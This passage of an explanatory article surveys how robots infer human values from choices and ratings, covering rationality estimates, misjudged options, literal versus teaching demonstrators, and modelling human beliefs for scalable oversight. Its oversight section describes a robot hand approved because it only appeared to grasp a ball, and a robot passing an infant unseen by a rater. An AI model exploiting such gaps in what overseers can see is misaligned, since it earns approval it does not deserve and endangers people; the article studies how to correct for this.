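| 0.1 | 0.561 | 0.296 | 0.143 | 2.73 | Short way |

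With β at 0.1, the robot treats the detour as mostly noise and does the opposite of what it would do with β at 1. The error is easy to correct in this example, because a second detour would raise the expected cost of the short way to about 3.3 and make the robot switch.

Overestimating β can do more lasting damage. Suppose the mother's h is 10 but she is often distracted, so her true β is 0.1 and she takes the long way only 69% of the time. In 20 trips she might take the long way 14 times and walk past the cot six times. A robot that assumes a β of 1 would expect almost no walks past the cot if h were 10, so it gives h = 1 a probability of more than 0.9999, even though 10 was one of the values it considered from the start. It then takes the short way, which has a true cost of 11.

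If the robot had instead considered 0.1 and 1 equally likely for β, the same 20 trips would have given h = 10 a probability of 0.54, and it would have taken the long way. Considering both values slows learning, because the robot has to allow for the possibility that any single choice was a slip.

However, estimating β doesn't always reveal what is wrong. Fourteen detours in 20 trips fit a distracted mother with an h of 10 and an attentive mother with β = 1 and an h of 2.85 equally well. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method likewise can't distinguish a poor hypothesis space from a poor model of the person. Choices with different stakes can help distinguish the two mothers. If the long way took 6 minutes, the distracted mother would still take it 62% of the time, and the attentive one only 10%.

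### Options the person did not have

A robot can also draw the wrong conclusion if it thinks a person had options that she didn't. In *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020), a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright. The arm is so hard to control that the best she can do is spill 75% of the coffee. A robot that thinks she could have made any movement concludes that she wanted to spill it.

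Jonnavittula and Losey proved that overestimating and underestimating people's options have different worst cases. If the robot overestimates a person's options, it may become completely certain of the wrong reward function, because an option the person never had would have scored higher under the right one. If it underestimates them, at worst it thinks the person had only one option and learns nothing.

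The proof assumes that people never make mistakes. If they do, leaving out an option can also make a wrong candidate more probable. Learning nothing can also be unsafe. Suppose a locked door blocks the long way, so the mother has to carry the soup past the cot. A robot that doesn't know about the door assigns almost no probability to h = 10. A robot that assumes she had no choice keeps its prior, which still leads it to walk past the infant.

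Even if the robot waits, people may never show everything they are able to do, because they have no reason to demonstrate bad options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculated that if a person with β = 5 can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, she has at most a 29% chance of turning it over even once in 50 demonstrations.

Their method instead generates alternatives that are similar to the demonstration or simpler. It adds small random errors to the movement, uses fewer joystick commands, or holds each command for longer. Most of these alternatives spill more coffee than the person did, so the robot infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright. In a study with ten students and three tasks, the method estimated the intended reward more accurately than both standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and a method that used only random errors. Participants also preferred it.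 The settings for generating alternatives need tuning, perhaps separately for each environment.

### Teaching and simply acting

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal person, who just pursues her goal, from a pedagogic person, who chooses her actions to teach the robot. In the paper's example, a robot sees someone walk on pavement and must infer whether walking on the grass is also acceptable. If it is, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is acceptable.

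Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half that the grass is fine. When it sees her take the pavement, it lowers that probability to one third if it assumes she is literal, and to zero if it assumes she is pedagogic. If the literal assumption is wrong, the robot draws too weak a conclusion, but if the pedagogic assumption is wrong, it may become certain of something false.

Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game where both players share a payoff, mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one is at least as bad as mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one. A robot that assumes the person is literal does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because the pedagogic person chooses her actions to help it. With a literal person, no robot can do better than this one, because its model of her is correct.

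They tested this on data from 60 people who moved through grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or worth −2 points. Some people earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned the points of a learner who would study their moves. The robot had to work out which of eight reward functions was true. As the theory predicts, the robot did significantly worse when it interpreted literal people as teachers than when it interpreted teachers literally. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the robot did slightly better when it interpreted them literally than when it assumed they were teaching, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

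Milli and Dragan found some evidence for their suspicion that people vary in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. They also found that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse inferences about their goals. The inference depends on how the predictions differ between reward functions, and a model can become more accurate overall while getting those differences wrong. This counts against robots that rely on people using a code, such as the robot that could identify a shape from a single block.

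### Judging what did not happen

People can also be wrong about what a robot did when they judge its behaviour. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the camera angle made it seem to be holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that a program should interpret such feedback as a judgement of what the person thought had happened. Her approval would then be evidence that she likes grasping.

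In their model, a person's rating depends on how strongly she believes each feature is present:

rating = sum over the features of (believed strength of the feature × its weight)

If the program knows her beliefs, it can solve these equations for the weights. Suppose the infant's father rates how bad each delivery is, in minutes, while watching through a camera that doesn't show the cot. The robot makes a 1-minute delivery that passes close to the infant, but he thinks it kept its distance and rates it 1. A robot that assumes he saw everything concludes that h is 0, while one that knows what he believed learns nothing about h from this rating. But if he wrongly believes that a 3-minute delivery passed close and rates it 13, a robot that knows his beliefs can infer that his h is 10.

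A person's ratings may leave some ambiguity about what she values. In an example from Lang and Forré, a person rates four pieces of computer code, one of which contains a security flaw that she doesn't notice. From her ratings, a program can work out how much she values simplicity, validity and the absence of syntax errors, but not how she feels about security flaws, so it could infer that she likes them. Adding a piece of code whose security flaw she does notice removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the first flaw.

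Nobody can describe another person's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of them can be enough. This model must be able to represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, and under it the person's ratings must leave no ambiguity about her values. A broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so it may need more varied ratings. Lang and Forré suggest building it from the internal features of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this. It would also have to represent what the person fails to notice, which may be the hardest part when the AI system she is judging knows more than she does.

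### What a check of the predictions can find

A robot can look for mistakes by comparing its predictions with what people do. The robot that became certain of h = 1 should expect the distracted mother to take 27% of the available detours. If that were right, the chance of her taking 14 or more in 20 trips would be about 1 in 14,000, so a simple check would reveal that something is wrong.

The same check detects no problem in the house with the locked door. If the mother carries soup past the cot on all ten trips, the robot becomes nearly certain that h is low, and such a run would occur 28% of the time if h were 0. The father's ratings through the camera are also perfectly consistent with h = 0. In both cases the robot is missing information about the person's situation, and has to get it from something other than the person's choices or ratings.

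| Source of error | Whether poor predictions reveal it | Possible remedy | What the remedy costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown mixture of values and irrationality | No | Assume something about how people choose | Behaviour alone can't confirm the assumption |
| True function missing from the candidates | Often, unless a known feature accompanies the missing one | Add candidates, or learn less from unexplained behaviour | More varied data, or a real concern ignored |
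| Wrong β | Often, especially when the stakes vary | Infer β as well | Slower learning |
| Options the person didn't have | Not if a wrong candidate also fits | Assume she had fewer options | The robot may learn nothing |
| Acting mistaken for teaching | Not reliably | Interpret people literally | Weaker conclusions from people who do teach |
| False beliefs about what the robot did | Not if the ratings are consistent | Model what the person believes | Knowledge of what she failed to notice |
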